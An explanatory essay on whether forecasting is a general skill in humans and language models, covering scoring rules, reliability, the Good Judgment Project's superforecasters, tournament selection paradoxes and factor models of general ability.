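# Is There a General Forecasting Ability in Humans and Language Models?

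## What a general forecasting ability would be, and how it would show in scores

Forecasting ability is the lasting trait that makes one forecaster predictably more accurate than another. Psychologists study it mainly through tournaments in which hundreds or thousands of people estimate the probability of events happening by a set date, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012. Some entrants do much better than others, and the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the best-known tournament, labelled its top 2% each year "superforecasters". Language models now answer the same sort of question on public tests such as ForecastBench.

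The trait that makes someone good at forecasting elections may or may not be general enough to help with oil prices or epidemics. An organisation that picks a forecaster or a model for its good record on one kind of question, and then relies on it for another kind, is assuming that the ability carries over.

Accuracy is how close a single forecast's stated probability came to what happened. Performance is a forecaster's record over a set of questions. Ability is the underlying trait, which can only be inferred from that record. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues) notes that Magnus Carlsen is the best chess player in the world and still sometimes loses. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) defines skill as a tendency towards "consistently strong relative performance". "Consistently" matters because one good run may be luck,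 and "relative" matters because a score is hard to interpret without knowing how other people did on the same questions.

### The Brier score

Most research on forecasters uses a score that Brier, a meteorologist at the U.S. Weather Bureau, devised in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that would not reward forecasters for announcing something other than what they believed.

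For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − y)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it does not (0.8 squared). Someone who believes the probability is 80% therefore expects an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

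Could that person expect to do better by stating some other number? Write q for the belief and p for the statement. Then:

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The stated probability p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. Stating either 100% or 60% when one believes 80% worsens the expected score by 0.04. A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) made this definition standard. Brier wrote less formally that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

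Two versions of the Brier score are in use. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", which doubles the score on a two-way question and gives a range of 0 to 2. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) uses that version, so a 75% forecast that comes true scores 0.125 instead of the 0.0625 it would score on the 0-to-1 scale. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale, so a Brier score of 0.2 is only a little better than that on the first scale but a good deal better on the second.

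A good Brier score requires calibration, meaning that of the events a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so they were overconfident. Someone who says 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also discriminates, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a set of ten forecasts that Brier worked through, it rained three times. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale, while the actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19. Two people can reach the same Brier score with different mixtures of calibration and discrimination, so accuracy is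 partly a mix of two skills even within a single topic.

The forecasting site Metaculus uses another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It penalizes confident misses far more heavily than the Brier score does. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In an invented example, 95 of 100 events happen. A bold forecaster gives every event a 99.9% chance, and a cautious one gives every event 85%. The bold forecaster wins on the Brier score (0.050 against 0.058) but loses on the logarithmic score (0.35 against 0.25). When forecasters are close, which one counts as abler therefore depends on how heavily the rule penalizes different mistakes.

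### When people answer different questions

Tournament entrants usually choose their questions. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues analysed, the average participant tried 121 of the 199 questions asked over two years. Raw scores can mislead in this situation because the q(1 − q) term in the algebra above sets a minimum expected score that differs between questions. A forecaster who knows the exact odds of a true coin-flip expects a score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that is 95% likely expects about 0.07, and so ranks far ahead on raw score despite giving a less accurate probability.

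Researchers usually correct for differences in question difficulty by standardising scores within each question. They subtract the average score of everyone who answered it and divide by the spread of their scores. Mellers and colleagues did this before testing whether anyone was consistently good. Standardising removes most of the advantage of picking easy questions, but the result still depends on who else answered. An equally good forecast gets a worse standardised score on a question that attracts only strong forecasters than on one that attracts everybody.

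Item response theory, which testing companies use for exams such as the SAT, goes further by estimating each person's ability together with each question's difficulty and how well the question distinguishes more able people from less able ones. A question that everyone gets roughly right does little to distinguish them, so it gets little weight. Setti and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 1,194 forecasters, using a single number for each person's ability.

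An entrant can also lower a raw Brier score simply by waiting, because questions tend to get easier as the deadline approaches and news comes in. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes scores that account for when a forecast was in place as well as how accurate it was. In four years of tournament data, covering 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, the choice of score changed the conclusions about who had foresight. It also cast doubt on whether training and teamwork, which had improved ordinary Brier scores in earlier studies, improve foresight as the paper defines it.

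### How much of a score is luck

Even with the same questions and the same timing, a record mixes ability with chance. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people and not chance. It depends heavily on the number of questions, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the relation. If scores on two single questions correlate at r, a set of k such questions has reliability

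k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Suppose r, the average correlation between scores on two questions, is 0.05, so doing well on one question barely predicts doing well on another. The total score then has a reliability of about 0.51 with twenty questions and about 0.84 with a hundred. Reliability rises because chance errors tend to cancel out over many questions, while the small consistent differences between forecasters add up.

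A figure as low as 0.05 is plausible. Mellers and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.88 (Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how well the questions agree with one another). By the same formula, this implies an average correlation between single questions of about 0.06 if one counts the 121 questions the typical participant tried, or 0.04 if one counts all 199. Single items on ordinary ability tests can be nearly as noisy. *Standard Formulation*, a set of teaching notes on test theory, puts the average correlation between items of the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test at about 0.08. Finding good forecasters is slow because it takes many questions. Tournaments take months, which is why *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* argues for a one-hour substitute.

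Reliability also determines how much to adjust a good record toward the average. The best guess at someone's true distance from the average is the observed distance multiplied by the reliability, so an entrant who finishes two standard deviations ahead of the field after twenty questions is probably about one standard deviation better. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, apply the same calculation to baseball, where year-to-year reliability is about 0.38. A player who bats .343 in a league that averages .260 should expect to bat about .291 the next year. Some of this season's top forecasters will likewise score closer to the average next season without having lost any skill.

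Reliability depends on who takes the test. The same hundred questions would give a lower reliability among superforecasters, whose abilities are close together, than among the general public. A high reliability is also not evidence of a general skill. The Spearman-Brown formula treats the questions as interchangeable, a strict condition that *Cronbach's Alpha and the Spearman-Brown Formula* calls parallel equivalence. If a test had fifty questions on economics and fifty on elections, and single questions correlated at 0.10 within a topic and at zero between topics, the average correlation over all pairs would be just under 0.05. The formula would again give 0.84, even though the test measured two unrelated skills. Revelle and Condon (2019), in *Reliability from α to ω*, make the general point that researchers have to test whether a measure has one dimension rather than assume it.

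### Comparing topics

The natural test of generality is to score people separately on each topic and see whether the scores correlate. However, luck adds noise to the scores, which makes the correlation between them lower than the correlation between the underlying skills. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904 (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, an observed correlation of 0.40 between two topics, measured with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, implies a correlation of 0.40 / √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.62, between the skills themselves. Spearman's own correction raised a correlation between brothers on mental traits from 0.52 to 0.81.

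Arguments about general ability rely heavily on this correction for attenuation, but its accuracy depends on the reliability estimates used. If both topics have reliabilities of 0.8, the same observed correlation of 0.40 implies a true correlation of 0.50. If both have reliabilities of 0.4, it implies a perfect correlation, meaning a single skill. The correction also assumes that luck in one topic is independent of luck in the other, which is not always true. A surprise war can move an oil price, an election and a refugee count together, so an entrant who happened to lean the right way scores well on all three. Some methodologists, including Borsboom and Mellenbergh, consider any correction based on classical reliability a mistake.

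With more than two topics there is a whole table of correlations to read. The one below is invented.

| | Elections | Armed conflict | Economics | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Armed conflict | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Economics | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Public health | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Every correlation off the diagonal is positive, so people who do well on any one topic tend to do well on each of the others. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. Spearman found it among school marks and mental tests, and used it in his other 1904 paper to argue for general intelligence.

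A general factor is one statistical variable that accounts for much of what the scores have in common. In this table, a single variable accounts for all of it. If elections have a weight (a "loading") of 0.8, armed conflict 0.7, economics 0.6 and public health 0.5, each correlation is the product of two topics' weights. For example, the correlation between elections and armed conflict is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers often express the strength of such a factor as the share of total variation that the best single weighted sum of the scores captures. Here that share is 57%. It would be 25% if the four topics' scores were uncorrelated and had equal spread.

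A positive manifold can appear even when the scores mostly reflect two skills. Suppose scores on elections and armed conflict correlate at 0.6, scores on economics and public health also correlate at 0.6, and every pair across the two groups correlates at 0.1. All six correlations are positive, but the best single sum of the scores captures 45% of the variation, and a separate contrast between the two groups captures another 35%. Much of the later dispute over Spearman's theory was about patterns like this one, with critics such as Louis Thurstone arguing that mental tests fall into groups.

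For comparison, general factors in human intelligence typically account for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). The figure can be much higher for AI systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examines eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding (not forecasting) and finds that all 28 pairwise correlations are positive, with an average of 0.82. In a core set of five benchmarks and 19 models, one factor captures 90% of the variation. After that factor is removed, a reasoning cluster and an execution cluster remain, so even a factor that large can leave some of the structure in the scores unexplained.

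### Four claims that sound like one

"Forecasting is a skill" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for the rest.

The most modest claim is that the differences between forecasters are real, so their scores vary more than luck alone would produce. One can check this by splitting each person's questions randomly into two halves and correlating the scores across people. If only luck were involved, the correlation would be near zero. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a correlation of 0.75 for 515 members of the Good Judgment Project, with about 21 questions in each half.

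Real differences in forecasting accuracy may be temporary. Someone between jobs might forecast very well while reading the news for three hours a day, then get worse after starting a new job. Detecting such a change requires comparing scores from different periods rather than random halves drawn from the same months. Between successive seasons of the same project, leaderboard ranks correlated at 0.37 and 0.44, well above zero but well below one. These correlations use ranks, whereas the 0.75 uses standardised scores, so the gap between them is not a precise measure of how much the differences fade.

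A forecaster can be consistently skilled on one topic without being skilled on others. A diplomat with twenty years in Moscow might forecast Russian events better than everyone else every season and be average on everything else. Testing whether skill carries across topics requires comparing the same people's performance on different topics. An early comparison comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.39 between the experts' calibration inside their specialty and outside it. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation would be 0.78 if both measures had a reliability of 0.5, and 0.49 if both had a reliability of 0.8. Some of the skill therefore carried over, but the raw correlation doesn't show whether it was half or nearly all.

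The strongest claim is that the differences between forecasters have one cause. A table of correlations cannot establish this, however large its general factor, because several separate advantages that tend to occur in the same people would produce the same table.

Most disagreement about forecasting ability concerns the last two of these claims. One view is that accurate forecasters share a single general skill at turning evidence into probabilities, which they apply to any question. A second view is that scores on different topics do rise and fall together, but because of many causes that happen to be correlated, such as intelligence, knowledge and effort. A third view is that forecasting skills are separate and mainly specific to particular subjects, so a good record on elections is weak evidence of how well the same person will forecast epidemics.

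## The view that accurate forecasters share one general skill

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, the psychologists who ran the Good Judgment Project, have made the best-known case that forecasting is a general skill. No one can be an expert on all of world politics, yet some people forecast it better than others over hundreds of questions and continue to do so in later years. On this view, those people share a way of working. They look up how often similar things have happened before, take evidence against their own opinions seriously, and revise their probabilities when news comes in. These habits should help as much with forecasting a presidential election in Taiwan as with forecasting Greece's credit rating. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, describe the best forecasters as "super-generalists" and suggest that good judgment is more unified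 than psychologists had supposed.

There is strong evidence that forecasting skill lasts, but less evidence that it carries over from one subject to another, and much of that evidence is indirect.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament for five university-based research groups. Each group recruited its own forecasters and developed its own method of combining their forecasts into one probability per question. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists among the subjects the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their forecasters. The tournament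 ran until 2015 and covered 481 questions over four seasons.

Tetlock and Mellers's entry, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, research centres, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers had to have a bachelor's degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. Most were American men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Anyone who forecast at least 25 questions in a season received a flat payment ($150 in the first year, $250 in the second) regardless of accuracy, so the main reward for forecasting well was a place on the leaderboard.

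The project's organisers randomly assigned some people to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, and some to teams of about 15 who shared news and argued over their forecasts. At the end of each season they put the top 2%, the superforecasters, in elite teams (five teams of twelve in the second season). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) warns against saying that Tetlock "discovered" that 2% of people are superforecasters. The organisers chose the cut-off, and it doesn't imply a natural gap between the people on either side.

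The project won easily. Its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86% of days, and they beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. But the win is only weak evidence about individual skill, which has to be judged from the records of individual people. Tetlock and colleagues attribute an advantage of roughly 10% to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, another 10% to training, and 10% more to teams and prediction markets. They attribute the largest gain, 35%, to better statistical methods for combining the forecasts.

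### Who was accurate in the first two years

Mellers and colleagues analyzed over 150,000 forecasts from the first two seasons of those records, made by 743 people on 199 events. To get stable estimates, they included only people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, which excluded casual entrants. They also left out the superforecasters, whose second year had been so different from everyone else's, but found that including them did not change the results.

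The average participant had a Brier score of 0.30 on the 0-to-2 scale. Someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers to every question would have done worse, scoring 0.53. By a simpler measure, participants were on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% by chance. Since the average participant did better than chance, the researchers could then ask whether some participants were consistently more accurate than others.

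The researchers ranked everyone after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had tried about 15 each, and then followed the 100 best and the 100 worst over the remaining 174 questions. The early leaders stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, by an average of 0.54 in standardised score. That is a large gap, since the standard deviation of participants' overall scores was only 0.29. Good luck on the first 25 questions can't explain it, because the comparison used only the later ones. Some of the gap probably reflects working conditions, though. A person in a good team in October was often still in a team the following spring, and would have had an advantage over an equally able person working alone.

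The researchers then looked for measures that correlated with accuracy. The table gives some of the results, with signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question (how often people updated) | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Reasoning with abstract patterns (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
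| Political knowledge, second-year test | 0.20 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers (Cognitive Reflection Test) | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together had a multiple correlation of 0.31 with accuracy. A multiple correlation is the correlation between the actual scores and the best prediction of them from several measures at once. The figure was 0.34 for training and teamwork, 0.54 for updating and deliberation, and 0.64 for all of these measures combined, which corresponds to about 41% of the variation in accuracy. Mellers and colleagues fitted these figures to their data and note that they would be smaller in a new sample.

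The researchers used a further model to examine how the measures might affect accuracy through one another. People who scored well on intelligence and political knowledge also updated their forecasts more often, which accounted for part of their advantage. Updating had the largest direct effect on accuracy (0.35 in standardised units, against 0.24 for intelligence and 0.16 for political knowledge). Part of this effect comes from the scoring, because Brier scores were averaged over days and people who returned to a question could use later news. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other effects remained strong.

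A puzzle test with no political content predicted accuracy in world politics about as well as a test of political knowledge did, which supports the general-skill view. If forecasting skill consisted mainly of knowing about particular countries, a test of abstract patterns would probably not predict accuracy so well. The same measures also predicted accuracy on both short and long questions, and on both close calls and clear-cut ones. However, the correlation between accuracy and scores on the puzzle test, Raven's matrices, fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice partly made up for differences in reasoning ability. We would also expect several different measures to predict accuracy if it had many separate causes.

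### The superforecasters in later seasons

Before analysing the superforecasters' results, the project's leaders informally asked experts whether the group's scores would move back toward the average in the next season, as scores that partly reflect luck tend to do. The experts disagreed completely. Some predicted that "your lucky 'supers' will soon regress toward the mean", and others thought that being called superforecasters would go to their heads. The optimists replied that past performance and IQ are the best predictors of future performance, and that the superforecasters had strong records and high IQs.

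As the optimists expected, Tetlock and colleagues found no regression toward the mean from the first year to the second, and the superforecasters improved in both calibration and discrimination. In the second year, their averaged forecasts beat the accuracy target IARPA had set for the fourth year. The project's fuller account, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), reports no regression two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics.

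That paper gives four explanations, which it treats as reinforcing one another, and Mellers, Baker and colleagues spell them out:

- Superforecasters had higher fluid and crystallized intelligence (roughly, reasoning power and accumulated knowledge) than the average forecaster, and were more open-minded.
- They had picked up skills specific to the task. They made finer distinctions on the probability scale, and they were more sensitive to scope, so that, for instance, they would give a government a better chance of surviving three months than of surviving a year.
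- They tried more questions and updated more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* adds that they scored higher on competitiveness and the desire to be the best.
- They worked in better surroundings. Elite teams shared more information than ordinary teams, discussed more, and went back over their successes and failures more thoroughly.

The paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and the created part could explain why their scores did not regress toward the mean. A season's score always contains some luck, so the top 2% must have lost some of it the next year, and something must have made up the loss. If scores follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.75, one would expect the top 2% to average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the first year and about 1.8 in the next, a drop of 0.6. Teamwork could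 make up a drop of that size. The correlation of 0.30 between teamwork and accuracy in the table above is equivalent to a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations between people in teams and people working alone, if the two groups are about equally large. The comparison is rough, because some superforecasters had already been in ordinary teams. Still, steady scores after a move to an elite team are compatible with a fair amount of luck in the original selection. Tetlock and colleagues recognised this difficulty and planned experiments to find out how superforecasters would have done without the label and how ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

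People often cite two other figures as proof that the skill lasts: a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next, and a 70% chance that a superforecaster keeps the title. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, traces both to page 104 of *Superforecasting*, the popular book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, rather than to a journal article. The similar figure of 0.64 in the 2015 study measures how well traits, conditions and behaviour predict accuracy. Kokotajlo adds that there was "some regression to the mean", which is consistent with 30% of superforecasters losing their status.

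The published correlations are lower than 0.65. Atanasov and Himmelstein report leaderboard correlations of 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. Forecasters who traded in the project's prediction markets, where the score was money earned, were less consistent, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.18. Differences in samples and scoring may explain part of the gap, so 0.65 is better read as the top of a range than as the settled value.

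The two numbers from the book are also hard to reconcile. If bell-shaped scores correlate at 0.65 from year to year, only about a quarter of one year's top 2% should make the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, something besides lasting ability must have helped them, unless they could keep the title without another finish in the top 2%. The elite teams are again the obvious possible source of that help.

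Even so, forecasting records are not only luck. Differences between people also appear outside the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, accuracy on one set of questions correlated with accuracy on another at 0.36 among 326 volunteers and at 0.54 among 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

### How often the weaker forecaster wins

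Even if forecasting skill is real, a tournament may be a poor way to find the most skilled forecasters. Aldous (2021) tested this in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* using simulations, where the true probability of every event is known, unlike in real life. His tournament has 100 questions, with true probabilities spaced evenly from 5% to 95%. Each contestant misses the true probability by a fixed amount, randomly too high or too low. For example, a contestant with an error of 10 percentage points will forecast either 25% or 45% when the true probability is 35%.

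When two forecasters compete, the better one usually wins, as one would guess. If one has an error of 10 points and the other an error of 15, the better one wins 78% of the time. A 10-point difference in error raises this to around 90%. So even after 100 questions, a clearly weaker forecaster still wins about one contest in four with the smaller gap and one in ten with the larger.

In a tournament with 300 contestants, Aldous spread their errors evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

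To see why, consider a simpler case in which all 100 events are fair coin flips. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25 in total (adding up squared errors on the 0-to-1 scale). Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 0.16 on a question when the guess leans the right way and 0.36 when it leans the wrong way. This person's total averages 26, which is worse, but it varies by about one point either way, so they beat the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Among a hundred such people, a good number will therefore win, while the best forecasters will finish together just behind them because they all give nearly the same answers.

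The paradox may not fully apply to real tournaments, because it depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave the best contestants an error of 15 points and the worst 45, the most accurate became the likeliest winners again, though less reliably than one might expect. His contestants also make independent mistakes. As Aldous points out, real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so they would not scatter around the truth so evenly. He concludes that the assumption behind promoting top performers "deserves some scrutiny", and adds that if selection matters less than people think, training must matter more.

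The objection applies more to individual superforecasters than to the group. A person who finished third out of thousands may well not be the third-best forecaster, or even in the top hundred. But the project promoted a whole group and then tested it on new questions, where earlier luck could not help.

Asking more questions makes it easier to tell a better forecaster from a weaker one, but the improvement is slow. The expected gap between their total scores grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the luck in that gap grows only with the square root. A forecaster with a 75% chance of beating a weaker rival over 100 questions would have about a 63% chance over 25 and a 91% chance over 400. This is why tournament organisers want about a hundred questions before they start choosing people. With 100 questions, the reliability formula in the previous section gives about 0.84, which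 is high enough to identify a strong group but not to rank its members. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with the resources to recruit thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

### Does the skill carry across topics?

A forecaster can have an excellent record on a mixed set of questions without being good at every subject. Suppose a tournament covers five topics equally and skill in one is unrelated to skill in the others. Leaving luck aside, someone who is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on two topics and exactly average on the other three will have an overall average one standard deviation above the mean. Few people do well on several unrelated topics at once, so the standard deviation of overall averages is only 0.45 times that of a single topic. This specialist in two topics would finish inside the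 top 2% and become a superforecaster. Forecasters described as "accurate across a wide array of topics" may therefore be good at all of them, or very good at some and average at the rest.

Mellers and colleagues tested this more directly. They sorted the 199 questions by region (the eurozone, Latin America, China and so on), scored each person separately on each region, and correlated the scores. They did the same for different question formats and for short, medium and long questions. All the correlations were positive, so people who forecast well for one region tended to forecast well for the others. In a factor analysis of each set, a single factor captured "a large proportion of the variance".

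This is the tournament's best direct evidence for the general-skill view, and it takes up one paragraph of the article. The case depends on the size of the correlations and the proportion of variance, but the article reports neither. Two separate skills can also produce correlations that are all positive, as the invented example in the previous section showed.

Without the table of correlations between regions, we can't tell how far the skill carries over from one region to another. Even with the table, we would have to account for the limited reliability of the scores. Suppose the questions fell into about eight regions. A typical participant, who tried 121 questions, would have answered about 15 per region. If single questions correlate at about 0.06, a score based on 15 of them has a reliability of about 0.49. Even if the skill were perfectly general, scores for two regions would correlate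 at only about 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.5 would therefore mean that the skill carries over completely, and 0.25 would mean that it carries over about halfway.

Two further problems limit what the regional result can show. First, questions about different regions can cover the same subject. Whether a Latin American president will leave office by June is much like whether an African one will, and someone who has learned that most leaders survive most six-month periods will do well on both questions but may know nothing about oil markets. Second, some of the agreement between regions came from the experiment itself. People in teams were more accurate than people working alone, presumably on most parts of the world, and this alone would make scores for different regions correlate. A cleaner analysis would compute the correlations separately within each experimental group.

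Tetlock's earlier study of political experts comes closer to comparing skill across subjects. The correlation between experts' scores inside and outside their specialties was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Atanasov and Himmelstein also list correlations from that study between short-range and long-range forecasts, which were 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. Skill therefore seems to have carried over somewhat better between time ranges than between fields, although measurement error lowers all four figures by unknown amounts.

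Mellers, Baker and colleagues looked for a general skill by giving superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates laboratory problems unrelated to forecasting the news. In one, participants had to estimate the probability that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has it, given that 1% of women have the disease and the test catches 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, because healthy women are so numerous that most positive results come from them. Among superforecasters, 40% got it right, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Other tasks measured whether people put consistent numbers on phrases like "likely" and whether they asked for the most informative evidence. Superforecasters did best, or tied for best, on every task.

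A combined score on these tasks correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. Correcting for measurement error raised the correlations to 0.73 and 0.84. These results are the basis for the suggestion that good judgment may be "a more unitary phenomenon than previously supposed".

Those correlations are high partly because of who was in the sample. The superforecasters were an elite picked from thousands of graduates, while many people in the comparison group were 20-year-old students. Combining such different groups produces a large correlation on almost any test on which graduates do better. The tasks correlated only weakly with one another (0.08 to 0.39, with an average of 0.20). More of the superforecasters knew the rule for combining evidence, or thought to apply it, but those who got a probability problem wrong were usually as far off as everyone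 else who got it wrong. The regular forecasters in this study had received no training in probabilistic reasoning, so knowing the rule may depend partly on what people had learned.

The study weakens the argument that superforecasters are just people who follow the news closely. It provides less evidence about whether the same person will forecast both elections and epidemics well, because it did not score anyone's forecasts by topic.

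### Models that give each person one ability

The item response models from the previous section give each forecaster a single number that works quite well, which might seem to show that accurate forecasters share one general skill. Researchers had to adapt these models from exams because forecasts, unlike exam answers, are not simply right or wrong. Merkle and colleagues (2016) transformed Brier scores so that they roughly followed a bell curve and could be used in place of exam marks. Bo and colleagues (2017) also used item response theory to estimate forecasters' underlying skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a version that accounts for when people made their forecasts.

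The model that Setti and colleagues fitted to 1,194 people handles forecasts of quantities, such as the rise in food prices over the past year. The questions came from the Forecasting Proficiency Test. A participant gives five increasing values that mark out the range of likely outcomes, and the model describes how widely that person's errors scatter:

spread of person j's errors on question i = σᵢ / exp(aᵢ × θⱼ)

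Here θⱼ (theta) is the person's ability, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. σᵢ is the question's difficulty, measured as the spread of errors for someone of average ability, and aᵢ is how much ability matters on that question. The spread of a person's errors is the question's difficulty divided by an amount that grows with ability. If σ is 1 and a is 0.5, the spread is 1 for an average forecaster, 0.61 for one a standard deviation above average, and 1.65 for one a standard deviation below. A computer estimates the values for all people and questions together, choosing those that best account for the forecasts people gave.

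The resulting ability estimate, θ, may differ from accuracy. The model also estimates an average error for each question, which it treats as uncertainty that nobody could have removed, and measures each person's scatter around that average. Setti and colleagues show that θ is highest for someone whose forecasts exactly match those the model expects, given what everybody said. Someone who alone foresaw a surprise would therefore get a lower θ for it. This makes θ similar to a score for closeness to the crowd's forecasts. In Good Judgment Project data, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that ability estimates from another item response model were very consistent between two halves of the questions (0.89) but correlated at only 0.30 with ordinary accuracy on the same questions. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, such estimates did much better and predicted accuracy on new questions nearly as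 well as past accuracy did.

The formula assumes that forecasting skill is general, because each person has one θ that applies to every question. The 32 questions that Setti and colleagues used cover finance, politics, technology and energy, but the model cannot represent someone who is good at finance and bad at politics. Suppose Ana is one standard deviation above average on financial questions and one below on political ones, and Ben is the reverse. If both answered equal numbers of each kind of question, the model would estimate a θ near zero for both and predict the same spread of errors for each on the next question about interest rates. With the values used above, Ben's errors would be spread almost three times as widely as Ana's.

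To test whether people are like this, one has to fit a second model that replaces θⱼ with a separate number for each subject, and estimate from the data how strongly those numbers correlate. If the correlations are close to 1, the extra numbers are unnecessary and the one-ability model was right. If they are 0.5, the one-ability model missed differences in how well a person forecasts different subjects. The larger model will always fit the existing data at least as well because it has more numbers to adjust, so the fair way to compare the two is on forecasts that weren't used to fit either.

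Setti and colleagues tested θ on new forecasts. They estimated it from three waves of their study, and it predicted accuracy well in two others. But they compared it with ordinary accuracy scores, not with a model that has several abilities. If both sets of waves contained a similar mix of topics, a single θ could predict well even in a population of people like Ana and Ben, because a person's average accuracy across finance and politics one month is a good guide to the same average the next month. A much harder test would be to estimate θ from the financial questions alone and use it to predict accuracy on the political ones.

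## The view that the shared factor has many causes

Mellers and colleagues did not report the correlations between regions in their article. If those correlations were high, skill would carry over from one region to another, but it might still come from several unrelated advantages rather than a single source. Psychologists have argued about this since Spearman found positive correlations among mental tests in 1904, and most of their arguments also apply to forecasting scores.

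Both sides accept that scores on different tests are correlated. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, researchers have found these correlations across many sets of tests, populations and cultures. Spearman explained them by proposing that every test draws on one general intelligence.

### Correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, had a different explanation. Suppose the mind contains many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Take 100 elements that vary equally from person to person, and let a test score be the sum of 60 of them, picked at random. A second test draws its own random 60. On average, 60% of the first test's elements also belong to the second, so the tests share 36. Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so

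correlation = shared elements / elements per test = 36 / 60 = 0.6

More generally, if each test draws on a random share p of the elements, the tests correlate at about p. In this imaginary population, strength in one element is unrelated to strength in another, so nobody has a general ability, yet all the correlations are positive. Two tests that each draw on 60 of the 100 elements must share at least 20, so no correlation can fall below a third.

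If two tests draw on different shares, p₁ and p₂, of a large pool of independent elements, they correlate at √p₁ × √p₂ on average. Each correlation is then the product of one number for each test, which is the pattern Spearman attributed to a single general factor. The invented table of four forecasting topics in the first section had this pattern, with weights of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The same table would appear if elections drew on 64% of the pool, armed conflict on 49%, economics on 36% and public health on 25%. McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, cites a 2007 proof by Bartholomew that Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable.

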